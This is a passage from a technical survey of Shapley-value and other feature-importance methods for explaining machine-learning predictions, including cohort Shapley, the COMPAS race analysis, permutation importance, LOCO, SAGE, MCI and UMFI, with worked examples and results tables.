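Correlation moves credit from one input to the other without changing the total. If the model does not use $x_2$, then $\beta_2=0$ and the share of $x_2$ is $\tfrac{\rho}{2}\beta_1x_2$. The formula also holds for the ten records, because the average of one 0-or-1 input given another is always a linear function of that other input. After rescaling, the case $(1,1)$ has $x_1=x_2=1$, $\beta_1=0.5$ and $\rho=0.6$, so the shares are again 0.35 and 0.15.

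Chen and colleagues showed the effect on real data from a US health survey. Using the records of 25,535 people, they fitted a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. They then explained the model's predictions with body mass index, which the model did not use, as a fifth input. Its interventional values were zero for everyone, but its conditional values were not, and including it made the other inputs less important. Chen and colleagues suggest using conditional values to detect a model that depends indirectly on a sensitive input its developers left out. They add that an analyst could also find the inputs that stand in for it simply by checking correlations.

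### The loan test

To test the case of the refused loan applicant, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict default, using data from LendingClub, a company that arranged loans between individuals. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by Shapley value, replaced up to ten of them with their means, one at a time, and recorded the predicted log odds of default (the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment). The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking.

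This result was inevitable because a logistic regression is linear in the log odds. Setting input $i$ to its mean lowers the log odds by exactly $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, which is the interventional value, so no other ranking could lower them faster. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the result follows from the formula. Setting inputs one at a time while holding the others fixed is itself an intervention on $f$, so the test confirms what interventional values measure but is not independent evidence that they help applicants.

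Hancox-Li and Kumar (2021), in *Epistemic values in feature importance methods*, object that a measure that is true to the model takes the model out of the context in which people use it. Applicants can rarely change one input without changing others, especially in credit data, where many inputs are probably correlated. For example, an applicant who takes a second job to raise their income may also change their recorded occupation and length of employment. A ranking that assumes all other inputs stay fixed could then lead them to take a step that does not work.

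Conditional values do not solve this problem. They reflect what people with higher incomes tend to be like, which may differ from what would happen to this applicant after a pay rise. Predicting that effect requires knowing how the applicant's real characteristics affect one another, and Janzing and colleagues designed their definition so that it would not need this knowledge. Interventional values remain the better choice for a narrower question, such as whether the bank's program uses a legally prohibited input.

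### The gene test

For the cancer researcher's case, Chen and colleagues used measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and picked 40 of the genes at random to be causal. They simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those 40 measurements plus noise. A good method should rank the 40 genes near the top.

They first fitted a Lasso model, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero. When several genes are strongly correlated, a Lasso model tends to keep one and drop the rest, and the one it keeps may not be causal. Interventional values give the dropped genes no credit. Conditional values spread credit across the group, and ranking genes by the average size of their conditional values recovered more of the 40 causal genes at each position in the list than ranking them by interventional values. The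 unused-input axiom is a disadvantage here, since a gene that one model ignores may still be worth testing in the laboratory.

The test has a more independent standard of success than the loan test because the experimenters chose the causal genes before fitting any model. However, its scope is narrow because the simulated response was a plain sum. Conditional values also give credit to genes that are merely correlated with causal ones, so they can help researchers decide which genes to study first but can't establish that a gene has an effect.

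Chen and colleagues then changed the model instead of the value function. They tried Elastic Net, a variant of the Lasso that tends to spread its coefficients over correlated inputs. Interventional values recovered more causal genes with the Elastic Net model than with the Lasso model, and did about as well as conditional values with the Lasso. Estimating the matrices for the conditional values took six hours on a laptop, while fitting the Elastic Net took seconds. For a linear problem of this kind, a researcher who wants to divide credit among correlated genes should therefore start by fitting a model that spreads its coefficients over them.

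## Explaining predictions with observed records only, 2019 to 2026

Computing interventional values requires running the model on cases that may not exist, and computing conditional values usually requires fitting further models of how the inputs depend on one another. In *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, Mase, Owen and Seiler (2019) proposed cohort Shapley, a measure that avoids both steps and uses only averages of recorded predictions.

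### Narrowing the cohort

The analyst chooses a target, the case to explain, and decides for each input which records count as similar to it. For a yes-or-no input, similar normally means equal. For a number such as income, it can mean within a fixed distance, within a percentage of the target's value, or in the same band. The cohort $C(S)$ contains every record that is similar to the target on all the inputs in $S$, whatever its other values are. The worth of $S$ is the cohort's mean prediction:

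$$v(S)=\frac{1}{|C(S)|}\sum_{i\in C(S)}f(x_i).$$

If $S$ is empty, the cohort is the whole dataset. Adding an input to $S$ can shrink the cohort but never enlarge it, and the cohort always contains the target. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the cohort's mean when that input is added, taken over all orders of adding the inputs.

In the ten records, the target is $(1,1)$, and two values count as similar only if they are equal. The shares are 0.35 and 0.15, the same as the conditional values, because with exact matching a cohort's mean is the conditional expectation within the dataset.

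Mase, Owen and Seiler (2021), in *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness*, describe cohort Shapley as changing knowledge rather than changing values. It measures how informative the target's value for an input is, but not whether a different value would have changed the prediction.

The cohort Shapley formula needs only one number per record, so the analyst can replace the predictions with actual outcomes or with residuals (outcomes minus predictions). Unlike the monotone influence measures, cohort Shapley also works for inputs with no natural order, and it gives every input zero when all the predictions are equal.

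### Influence that comes from an impossible case

Mase and colleagues illustrate the danger of synthetic inputs with three yes-or-no inputs and the function

$$f(x)=x_1x_2(1-x_3).$$

The combination $(1,1,0)$ is impossible and the other seven are equally common. Since $f$ equals 1 only at $(1,1,0)$, it is 0 for every case that can occur, so there is no variation in its output to explain.

Suppose an analyst explains the case $(1,1,1)$ by comparing it with the baseline $(0,0,0)$. Both are possible and both have a prediction of 0. But to find the worth of $\{x_1,x_2\}$, the analyst combines the first two values of the case with the third value of the baseline. This gives the impossible input, so the set has a worth of 1. Every other set has a worth of 0. The Shapley values are then 1/6 for $x_1$, 1/6 for $x_2$ and −1/3 for $x_3$. Averaging over baselines drawn from the seven possible cases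 can still give nonzero values, such as −1/42, −1/42 and 1/21 for the case $(0,0,0)$. Cohort Shapley gives zero to all three inputs for every target, because every cohort has a mean of 0.

The same missing combination also causes cohort Shapley to give a nonzero share to an input the model doesn't use. The table shows the cohort Shapley shares for $f(x)=x_1-2x_2$ and the target $(0,0,0)$, with and without the eighth combination.

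| Combinations that occur | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | −0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| All except $(1,1,0)$ | −0.55 | 0.95 | 0.03 |

Removing one combination makes the inputs dependent. Someone who learns that $x_3=0$ can now rule out $x_1=x_2=1$, which raises the expected prediction from −3/7 to −1/3.

Impossible combinations of input values are common in practice. *RelShap* (2026) checked standard Shapley computations against rules about which values can occur together in a database. Average violation rates ranged from 64% to 93%, depending on the datasets and the number of rules checked. Enforcing the rules changed the inputs' ranking more than random variation would. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) responds to the objection of Mase and colleagues but still runs the model on new cases. Its method limits how far each value can move,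 and the paper proves that the new cases follow the same distribution as the data if a Gaussian copula describes the inputs.

Synthetic inputs also make it possible to cheat an audit. Mase and colleagues cite 2020 work by Dylan Slack and others, who built a model that treated real people unfairly but behaved well on synthetic inputs, so it looked fair when explained with SHAP and LIME. This trick doesn't work on an auditor who uses only recorded predictions.

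Mase and colleagues also argue that users cannot trust an explanation that relies on impossible cases, but users may disagree. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts compared several kinds of Shapley value and gave the highest clarity rating to the one that draws every unknown input separately, which is the most likely to produce impossible combinations. An explanation can be clear and wrong, so this finding is evidence about what people accept rather than which measure is right.

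### What the method needs

Like cohort Shapley, TreeSHAP uses only observed values. Lundberg and others published it in 2020 as a fast version of SHAP for models made of decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases into groups, called leaves, by applying a series of tests to their inputs. Mase and colleagues describe TreeSHAP as setting the worth of $S$ in a single tree to the average over the records in all leaves consistent with the known values.

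A tree for $f(x)=x_1$ splits only on $x_1$. Knowing that $x_2=1$ rules out neither leaf, so $v(\{2\})=0.5$ and $x_2$ gets no credit. TreeSHAP thus gives (0.5, 0) on the same ten records for which cohort Shapley gives (0.35, 0.15). The results differ because TreeSHAP uses the fitted tree to define which records are similar, so inputs that the tree never splits on have no effect. Mase and colleagues object that defining similarity this way makes the comparison group hard to explain to someone who believes the model treated them unfairly.

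The table covers four of the eight methods they compare. KernelSHAP is the regression version of SHAP, and baseline Shapley is the single-baseline method that Sundararajan and Najmi prefer.

| Property | Cohort Shapley | Baseline Shapley | TreeSHAP | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only observed combinations | yes | no | yes | no |
| Can credit an unused input | yes | no | no | no |
| Needs only the predictions | yes | no | no | no |
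| Works with any model | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Avoids exponential cost | no | no | yes | yes |
| Requires no choices by the user | no | no | yes | no |

Of the eight methods, they list only one other that can credit an unused input, a method by Frye and colleagues. This seems too strict, because the conditional method of Aas and colleagues can also credit an unused input whenever it is correlated with a used one.

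### Race and the COMPAS scores

Mase and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, which Julia Angwin and others had published in 2016. They used the records of 5,278 Black and White defendants, with five inputs: race, gender, age in three bands, number of prior arrests in five bands, and whether the charge was a felony. COMPAS, which did not use race as an input, places each defendant in one of ten risk levels. They counted levels 5 to 10 as a prediction of reoffending, and compared it with whether police arrested the person again within two years.

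Race nevertheless raised the prediction for every Black defendant and lowered it for every White defendant. The table shows average shares from the 2021 paper, where a prediction of reoffending counts as 1 and any other prediction as 0.

| Input and group | Share of prediction | Share of actual reoffending | Share of residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, Black defendants | +0.067 | +0.032 | −0.035 |
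| Race, White defendants | −0.101 | −0.048 | +0.054 |
| Gender, men | 0.000 | +0.021 | +0.020 |
| Gender, women | −0.002 | −0.085 | −0.083 |

The last column equals the second minus the first, apart from rounding, because of the additivity axiom. The negative residual share for Black defendants means that they reoffended less often than COMPAS predicted, and the positive share for White defendants means that they reoffended more often. The gap for gender is larger. Being a woman was associated with much less reoffending but hardly affected the predictions, so COMPAS overestimated the risk for women. An analysis of the predictions alone would have missed this overestimate.

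The shares also divide up the racial gap in the predictions. COMPAS predicted reoffending for Black defendants about 25 percentage points more often than for White defendants. Subtracting one group's average shares from the other's attributes 17 of these points to race, 4 to prior arrests, 3 to age and most of the rest to the charge. Race can account for two thirds of the gap, even though COMPAS never received it as an input, because it can act as a proxy for information that COMPAS used but the dataset lacks. Race can also reflect differences within a band, for example between people with one prior arrest and people with three.

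Mase and colleagues measured uncertainty with the Bayesian bootstrap, repeating the calculation 1,000 times with new random weights on the records. The residual shares of race were clearly below zero for Black defendants and clearly above zero for White defendants, among both men and women. Because no weight is exactly zero, the target always stays in its own cohorts, so the method also gives an interval for a single person. They show one for the Black defendant whose residual share for race was the most negative. This interval is wider than those for groups, and it does not account for the fact that they chose this person for an extreme value.

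These intervals cover the uncertainty from a limited sample, but not from the choice of bands or inputs. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* reports that software for global conditional Shapley importance still lacked intervals with proven coverage in 2026, and proposes a method to supply them.

Local values can reveal exceptions to the general pattern. Race usually made a false prediction of reoffending more likely for Black defendants and less likely for White ones, but for a few people the effect was reversed. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the two groups separated clearly and the disadvantage for Black defendants was greater.

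Mase and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether COMPAS is fair. They warn that a missing input could change the size or even the sign of these effects, and that the data are probably inadequate for judging the tool. They also cite a 2020 study by Cynthia Rudin and others, which found no evidence that the scores depend on race except through age and criminal history. The two results are compatible, because a score that depends on race only through other inputs can still differ greatly by race. The results from Mase and colleagues are good evidence of who received high scores, but not of how COMPAS produced them.

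### Credit for an input the model hardly uses

The COMPAS program is secret, so nobody could check the shares against it. In the 2019 paper, Mase and colleagues also explained a model they fitted themselves, which predicts house prices in 506 areas around Boston from 13 inputs. They compared cohort Shapley with baseline Shapley for one area, using the average of all areas as the baseline.

The crime rate had the largest influence under baseline Shapley but one of the smallest under cohort Shapley. In the data, no area has both a high crime rate and a large share of land reserved for big plots. Baseline Shapley required predictions for synthetic areas far from any real one, and for one of these the model predicted about half the price of the real area. Mase and colleagues believe this unreliable prediction inflated the influence of crime.

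The share of land reserved for big plots showed the opposite pattern. The model hardly used it, if at all, and baseline Shapley gave it a value of zero, but cohort Shapley ranked it among the three most influential inputs. Its cohort value was high because areas with many big plots have few poor residents, and the model relied heavily on how many residents are poor. A high cohort value therefore does not show that the model uses an input. Mase and colleagues similarly warn that a large cohort value for a protected input such as race does not prove redlining but calls for further investigation.

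### When the target has no company

Exact matching works poorly when the target's values are rare. If none of them occurs in any other record, credit is split equally among the inputs, as Sundararajan and Najmi described. This does not happen when the values are common and only their combination is unique.

A single column of unique values is enough to distort the result. Suppose the analyst adds the ten records' serial numbers as a third input.

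| Inputs included | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Serial number |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0.35 | 0.15 | – |
| $x_1$, $x_2$ and serial number | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The model does not use the serial number, yet it gets as much credit as the one input the model does use, because it identifies the target record and therefore the prediction. Incomes recorded to the cent would have much the same effect.

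A similarity threshold avoids this problem, but the shares then depend on the threshold. If it is too narrow, the shares approach an equal split. If it is so wide that every record counts as similar on every input, every cohort is the whole dataset and every share is zero. With a threshold in between, the most refined cohort may contain records besides the target. The shares then add up to that cohort's mean prediction minus the overall mean, and the cohort's mean may differ from the target's own prediction.

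Mase and colleagues accept that choosing thresholds is a burden, but prefer it to leaving the choice to a second opaque model. People can debate, one input at a time, what counts as a similar age or income. Mase and colleagues also cite statistical work on related problems that finds little benefit in using more than about five or ten bands. That range is a useful starting point, but an analyst should repeat the calculation with several thresholds and report any input whose share changes much.

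Reasonable thresholds can still leave too few records. If half of all records are similar to the target on each of ten independent inputs, only about one in a thousand is similar on all ten. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes more generally that approximate matching does not fully solve this problem, and that averages conditional on many inputs can remain inaccurate. The COMPAS data were unusually favourable because their five inputs have only 120 possible combinations, with an average of about 44 defendants for each.

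### From five inputs to a thousand

Computing cohort Shapley exactly requires a mean for each of the $2^d$ sets of inputs. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*, avoid this cost by removing dissimilar records gradually. They give each input $j$ a setting $z_j$ between 0 and 1. If $J_i$ is the set of inputs on which record $i$ differs from the target, the record has the weight

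$$s_i(z)=\prod_{j\in J_i}(1-z_j),$$

and the worth of the settings $z$ is the weighted mean prediction

$$v(z)=\frac{\sum_i s_i(z)f(x_i)}{\sum_i s_i(z)}.$$

When every setting is 0, all records count fully. When $z_j$ is 1, records that differ from the target on input $j$ drop out. The analyst raises all the settings together from 0 to 1 and credits each input with the change that its own setting produces:

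$$\psi_j=\int_0^1\frac{\partial v}{\partial z_j}(\alpha,\dots,\alpha)\,d\alpha.$$

This adapts integrated gradients, a 2017 method that adds up the slope of $f$ along a straight line from a baseline to the target. The adaptation uses the slope of the weighted mean instead, so $f$ doesn't have to be smooth or even available. Each step along the line takes time proportional to the number of records times the number of inputs. For the ten records, the result is 0.335 for $x_1$ and 0.165 for $x_2$, close to the exact 0.35 and 0.15.

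Hama and colleagues prove that the approximation should be good when the number of inputs is much larger than the logarithm of the number of records, provided that every other record differs from the target on at least a fixed fraction of the inputs. The method would match cohort Shapley exactly if $v$ were linear in each setting separately. The numerator and denominator of $v$ are both linear in this way, but their ratio generally is not. With many inputs, the other records lose nearly all their weight over most of the range of settings, so the denominator is close to 1 and $v$ is close to its numerator.

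The proof works because, for most sets of inputs, the target is alone in its cohort. The shares therefore depend on the few sets that leave other records for comparison. This makes the approximation faithful to cohort Shapley, but it does not make cohort Shapley more informative when there are so many inputs.

They first tested the method on particle collisions recorded at CERN, where a neural network predicts a mass from 16 inputs. Their test adds inputs in order of claimed importance, and a ranking scores higher the faster the result moves towards the target record's prediction. The result is the mean prediction for a cohort of records in one version of the test and the network's output on synthetic inputs in the other.

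| Method | Score using cohorts | Score using synthetic inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Cohort Shapley | 10.2 | 5.8 |
| Gradual version | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Kernel method adapted from Aas and colleagues | 6.6 | 8.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.3 | 18.3 |
| KernelSHAP | – | 18.5 |

The two columns use different comparisons, so methods can only be ranked within each column, and one ranking is the reverse of the other. Hama and colleagues acknowledge that the cohort test may be unfair to interventional methods, so they added the other test. Each test favours the methods that share its definition of influence, as the loan test did. The useful result is that the gradual version comes close to exact cohort Shapley on both tests.

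The second test explained how readily each of 2,000 molecules dissolves in fat rather than water, using 1,024 yes-or-no inputs that record which chemical fragments the molecule contains. With so many inputs, cohort Shapley can't be computed exactly, but it can be estimated by sampling random orders. The gradual version took about half a second per molecule and scored 0.32, while sampling half a million values took 75 seconds and scored 0.15. Going by the proof, sampling probably scored lower because the first few inputs in a random order usually reduce the cohort to the target alone, and the remaining thousand or so then change nothing.

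For the two molecules they examined closely, the signs of the main contributions agreed with known chemistry. For example, nitrogen makes a molecule more soluble in water, and the input that records nitrogen had a negative share. For one of the two, which had the model's largest error, they compared the shares for the actual value with those for the prediction. The biggest shortfall came from a fragment present in only 26 of the 2,000 molecules. Its share was 0.032 in the actual value and 0.009 in the prediction, apparently because the model had seen the fragment too rarely to learn its effect. An analyst could not find this by querying the model, because residuals exist only for cases with a known outcome.

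### Alternatives that also work from records

Hama and colleagues identify two methods besides cohort Shapley that could handle the COMPAS data, although the 2023 comparison presented cohort Shapley as the only one. The first is the direct prediction method of Frye and colleagues, which fits a network to the recorded predictions. *Uncertainty Quantification for Local Model Explanations Without Model Access* (Ahn, Grana and colleagues, 2023) describes the second, which fits simple curves to the recorded predictions near the target and resamples the records to obtain an uncertainty interval. In simulations, its intervals balanced width and reliability better than those from ordinary regression or existing Bayesian methods.

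Another approach identifies input values that are sufficient for a prediction, instead of dividing credit among the inputs. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (2024) studies explanations of this kind that an analyst checks against a dataset rather than against every possible input. One of its axioms requires that adding records can eliminate explanations but never create them. For example, among the eight matched records, $x_2=1$ always occurs with a prediction of 1, so it seems sufficient to explain that prediction. Adding the record $(0,1)$, which has a prediction of 0, eliminates that explanation.

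Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) trained ExplainerPFN, a neural network, on many artificial datasets to estimate Shapley values from inputs and predictions alone. Given a new dataset, it returns the attributions that are most probable based on its training datasets. It uses no explicit rule to compare the target with similar records, so the analyst does not have to choose thresholds, but its answer depends on how closely the artificial datasets resemble the real one. Unlike cohort Shapley, it also has no comparison groups whose members a defendant could ask to see when disputing the result.

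## Measuring what predicts the outcome rather than what one model uses, 2018 to 2026

Cohort Shapley and ExplainerPFN start from predictions that a model has already made. A disease researcher may have no model to explain and only want to know which measurements help predict who gets the disease. The researcher then fits models as tools and scores each input by how much it adds to their accuracy on labelled records.

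### Shuffling one column

Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The analyst shuffles one input's values among the records and measures how much the model's average error rises:

$$\text{PI}_j=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Bigl[L\bigl(y_i,f(x_i^{\pi,j})\bigr)-L\bigl(y_i,f(x_i)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $L$ is a measure of error, such as the squared difference, and $x_i^{\pi,j}$ is record $i$ with a shuffled value for input $j$. The method is fast because it needs only one fitted model. Suppose the actual outcome in the ten records is $y=x_1$ and the model is $f(x)=x_1$. Shuffling $x_1$ raises the mean squared error from 0 to 0.5 on average, and shuffling $x_2$ leaves it at 0.

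Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, argue that permutation importance misleads when the inputs are correlated and the model is flexible. Shuffling an input creates combinations of values unlike any in the training data, so the score depends on how the model extrapolates. They simulated 2,000 records with ten inputs and an outcome that was a weighted sum of those inputs plus a little noise. Inputs 1 to 5 all had a weight of 1, so they should have ranked equally. When inputs 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.9, random forests and neural networks ranked them above inputs 3, 4 and 5, and often above input 9, which had a weight of 1.2. Linear models ranked every input correctly because the true relationship was also linear, so they extrapolated accurately.

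A smaller simulation shows how the error arises in a forest. The outcome depends only on $x_1$, but $x_1$ and $x_2$ are strongly correlated, so the records lie along a diagonal. Shuffling $x_2$ moves a record into an empty corner, where $x_1$ is low and $x_2$ is high. A tree's prediction there is the average outcome of the records in the same leaf. In many trees, these records come from the far end of the diagonal, where $x_1$ is also high, so the prediction changes a great deal and $x_2$ looks important. Neural networks err differently because their predictions in the corners vary widely from one fit to the next.

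### Refitting without the input

Hooker and Mentch recommend removing the input and fitting a new model, which only has to predict for real combinations of the remaining inputs. Jing Lei and others had proposed this in 2018 as leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO. To define it, let the worth of a set of inputs be its predictive power, the reduction in error that the best possible model $g$ achieves with those inputs compared with the best constant guess $c$:

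$$v(S)=\min_c E[L(c,Y)]-\min_g E[L(g(X_S),Y)].$$

The LOCO score of input $j$ is $v(N)-v(N\setminus\{j\})$. With squared error, $v(S)$ is the amount of the outcome's variance that the inputs in $S$ explain. Shapley effects use a function of the same form, but for the model's output rather than the real outcome.

In the ten records, dropping $x_2$ costs nothing, and dropping $x_1$ costs 0.64 of the outcome's variance because $x_2$ alone explains the other 0.36.

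Hooker and Mentch also tried refitting the model after shuffling the input, and replacing the input with random draws from its distribution given the others, with and without refitting. All of these gave nearly the same ranking as dropping the input. In a linear model with coefficient $\beta_j$, permutation importance is $2\beta_j^2$ times the variance of $x_j$, while the LOCO score is about $\beta_j^2$ times the variance of the part of $x_j$ that the other inputs can't predict. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* shows that if the model predicts perfectly and the error is squared, the importance computed from the conditional draws is exactly twice the numerator of the total Sobol' index. For $x_1$ in the ten records, this is $2\times0.16=0.32$.

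Hooker and Mentch used a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 inputs. Temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation importance but low when they shuffled it and refitted the forest, probably because the data also record how warm it felt. The low rank does not show that temperature has little to do with rentals. Refitting avoids extrapolation, but it measures only what an input adds when all the others are available, so two exact copies of a vital input both score zero. Hooker and Mentch suggest removing correlated inputs in pairs to detect this.

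### Why one accurate model is not enough

When inputs carry overlapping information, a model can reach the same accuracy by using different combinations of them, and the fitting procedure settles on one for reasons unrelated to what is being studied. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (Catav, Fu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a scientist who studies what determines salaries and includes each worker's previous salary among the inputs. The previous salary reflects education, experience and gender, so the model might use almost nothing else. A faithful explanation of that model would then rate gender as unimportant, even if gender affects pay.

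In *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024), De Marchi, Kosorok and de Marchi argue that only refitting can reveal which inputs belong to the process that generated the data. Changing the values of an input that a fixed model uses generally raises its error, even if another model could do equally well without that input. Refitting without the input gives the model a chance to recover the lost accuracy.

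But their own example shows that refitting isn't enough. The outcome is $y=x_1+x_2+\varepsilon$, and a third input is $x_3=x_1+x_2+\varepsilon+\gamma$, where $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ are noise. They treat $x_3$ as redundant, but it equals $y+\gamma$, the outcome plus a little noise, so it contains information about $\varepsilon$ that $x_1$ and $x_2$ lack. Dropping it would make even the best model worse. A symptom also predicts a disease without causing it. No score based on predictive power can therefore separate causes from effects unless the analyst adds causal assumptions.

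### Sharing out predictive power

LOCO considers only what an input adds to all the others. The opposite approach scores each input by what it predicts alone, which misses interactions such as the one between two fair coins when the outcome is whether they differ. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, consider every set of inputs and divide the predictive power with the Shapley value. Their measure, SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), fits a single model and hides inputs by averaging over them:

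$$v_f(S)=E\bigl[L(E[f(X)],Y)\bigr]-E\bigl[L(E[f(X)\mid X_S],Y)\bigr].$$

If $f$ is the best possible model and the loss is squared error, $v_f$ equals $v$ and SAGE describes the data. Otherwise, it describes how much each input improves this particular model's predictions. For $f(x)=x_1$ in the ten records, the SAGE values are 0.82 and 0.18 as shares of the variance, the same as the Shapley effects. But Covert and colleagues' algorithm draws the hidden inputs independently of the known ones, which changes the values to 1 and 0. As with SHAP, the computed values can differ from the defined ones, so anyone who reports SAGE values should state how they hid the inputs.

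The Shapley population variable importance measure (SPVIM), introduced by Brian Williamson and Jean Feng in 2020, applies the Shapley value to $v$ itself. The analyst refits a model for each sampled set of inputs, so the result doesn't depend on which inputs one model happened to use. SPVIM also provides confidence intervals. Its values for the ten records are 0.82 and 0.18. These don't depend on a method for hiding inputs, because SPVIM doesn't hide inputs from a fitted model.

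Neither measure is a reliable method for choosing inputs. Sarpong and Commey cite counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, who found that Shapley's axioms do not guarantee a good selection. In the ten records, for example, $x_2$ gets 0.18 even though anyone who has $x_1$ can discard it.

### Taking the largest contribution

Catav and colleagues object that the Shapley value penalises thorough measurement. Suppose three fair coins are tossed, and the outcome is 1 if the first lands heads and at least one of the others does too. The worth of a set of recorded tosses is its mutual information with the outcome. If a scientist records the first coin four times, each copy's Shapley value is lower than that of either other coin.

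| Measure | First coin | Second coin | Third coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, each coin recorded once | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Shapley value, first coin recorded four times | 0.15 per copy | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Largest contribution, in either case | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A biologist who suspects one biochemical pathway and measures many molecules from it could, for the same reason, end up with low scores for all of them. Catav and colleagues propose marginal contribution importance (MCI), which scores an input by the most it adds to any set:

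$$I_j=\max_{S\subseteq N}\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

They derive it from three axioms. An input's importance must be at least what the input adds to all the others, removing other inputs must never increase that importance, and the score must be the smallest that meets these two requirements. If $S$ is the set to which $j$ adds the most, removing every input outside $S$ except $j$ leaves a dataset in which $j$ adds that largest amount to all the others. By the first axiom, its importance there is at least that amount. By the second, restoring the removed inputs can't lower it, and the third rules out anything higher.

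The table shows how the measures differ in the ten records, with explained variance as the worth.

| Measure | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| LOCO | 0.64 | 0 |
| Each input alone | 1 | 0.36 |
| SPVIM | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| MCI | 1 | 0.36 |

The MCI scores sum to more than the variance available, so they are not shares of it. Their advantage is that adding a copy of an input leaves every score unchanged.

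In an earlier version of the paper, Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020) tested this on 50 genes from 571 patients with one of four types of breast cancer. They fitted a logistic regression for each sampled set of genes and checked whether genes with known links to the disease ranked highest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, MCI scored 1.00 for its top three genes, the Shapley value scored 0.77 and leaving genes out scored 0.30. When they added three copies of the top gene, MCI's top three stayed the same, but that gene dropped in the Shapley ranking and the third-placed gene rose to first.

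The second result follows from the definition. Scoring each gene alone also reached 1.00, so the first result is less of a success for MCI than it seems. The researchers infer that these genes interact little, so the data were not a test of MCI's main advantage over single-input scores.

### Removing shared information first

MCI can credit an input that has no connection to the outcome. For example, a sensor may pick up a useful signal plus background noise, while a second input records only the noise. The second input predicts nothing by itself, but subtracting it from the sensor's reading recovers the signal, so the second input's largest contribution is high. The 2022 version of *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* rejects the axiom behind this result when the aim is to explain the data, although the credit is appropriate when the aim is prediction.

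Janssen, Guan and Robeva (2023), in *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance*, propose a measure, UMFI, that should give the noise no credit. Before scoring input $j$, the analyst transforms the other inputs into a set $\tilde S_j$ that is independent of $x_j$. The score is what $x_j$ then adds:

$$U_j=v(\tilde S_j\cup\{x_j\})-v(\tilde S_j).$$

The transformation may use only the original inputs, and its output together with $x_j$ must preserve all the information those inputs contain about the outcome. One method predicts each of the other inputs from $x_j$ by linear regression and keeps the residuals. Another, optimal transport, reshapes the distribution of each of the other inputs so that it is the same at every value of $x_j$.

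Janssen and colleagues want an input to score above zero exactly when it is "blood related" to the outcome, meaning that one causes the other, directly or through other variables, or they share a cause. They prove that their score does this for Gaussian data if linear regression removes the dependence, predictive power is proportional to mutual information, and the data are faithful to the causal graph. Faithfulness means that causal effects don't cancel out and leave related variables independent. The graph must also include all common causes, although the analyst need not have measured them. Even then, a positive score doesn't show the direction of causation.

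The scores depend on the Gaussian assumption. For Gaussian inputs with a correlation of 0.6 and an outcome equal to $x_1$, the scores are 1 and 0.36, as with MCI. In the ten records, the only exact way to remove $x_2$ from $x_1$ is to keep just whether the two inputs match. Whether they match is independent of $x_2$ and doesn't help predict the outcome alone, but combined with $x_2$ it determines the outcome, so $x_2$ scores 1, as does $x_1$. Linear regression does worse still. It leaves a different residual for each of the four combinations of inputs, so a flexible model can predict the outcome exactly from the residual alone, and both inputs score 0. Janssen and colleagues tested only continuous inputs, so their results may not carry over to yes-or-no data.

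They ran four simulations, each with four inputs and 1,000 records, and repeated each one 100 times with random forests as the learner.

| Simulation | MCI | UMFI |
|---|---|---|
| $y=x_1+x_2+\text{sign}(x_1x_2)+x_3+x_4$, independent inputs | $x_1$ and $x_2$ highest, as they should be | same |
| Same formula, but $x_1$ correlated with $x_2$, and $x_3$ with $x_4$ | all four about equal | $x_1$ and $x_2$ highest |
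| $y=x_1+x_2$, with $x_3$ a near-copy of $x_1$ and $x_4$ unrelated | some credit to $x_4$ | $x_4$ close to zero |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ unrelated to $y$, but useful for removing noise from $x_3$ | over half of all credit to $x_1$ and $x_2$ | $x_1$ and $x_2$ about zero |

In the second simulation, MCI missed the interaction because $x_1$ adds less to any set that already contains the input it is correlated with. In the last simulation, UMFI assigned most of the importance to $x_4$, which was the outcome plus noise. Because $x_4$ is an effect of the outcome, the ranking would mislead someone looking for causes.

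Janssen and colleagues then returned to the breast cancer data. They kept ten genes with known links to the disease and shuffled the values of the other 40 among patients, so any remaining association was accidental. To make MCI feasible to compute, they approximated it using only small sets of genes. The table gives the results over 200 random samples of 500 patients.

| Method | Linked genes scored above zero | Shuffled genes scored zero | Typical spread of scores | Inputs processed in an hour |
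|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCI, approximate | 10 of 10 | 0 of 40 | 6.6% | 130 |
| UMFI, linear regression | 10 of 10 | 39 of 40 | 41.9% | about 4,000 |
| UMFI, optimal transport | 10 of 10 | 31 of 40 | 28.5% | about 3,000 |

MCI failed on the shuffled genes because it scores each input by the largest of many differences between two estimated accuracies. The estimates are noisy, so the largest difference is usually positive even when the true value is zero. An analyst could deliberately shuffle an input to see how high a meaningless score can be. UMFI's scores vary more from run to run, but it needs only two models per input, so averaging over many runs is practical. Exact MCI needs a model for every set of inputs and could handle only 19 inputs in an hour.

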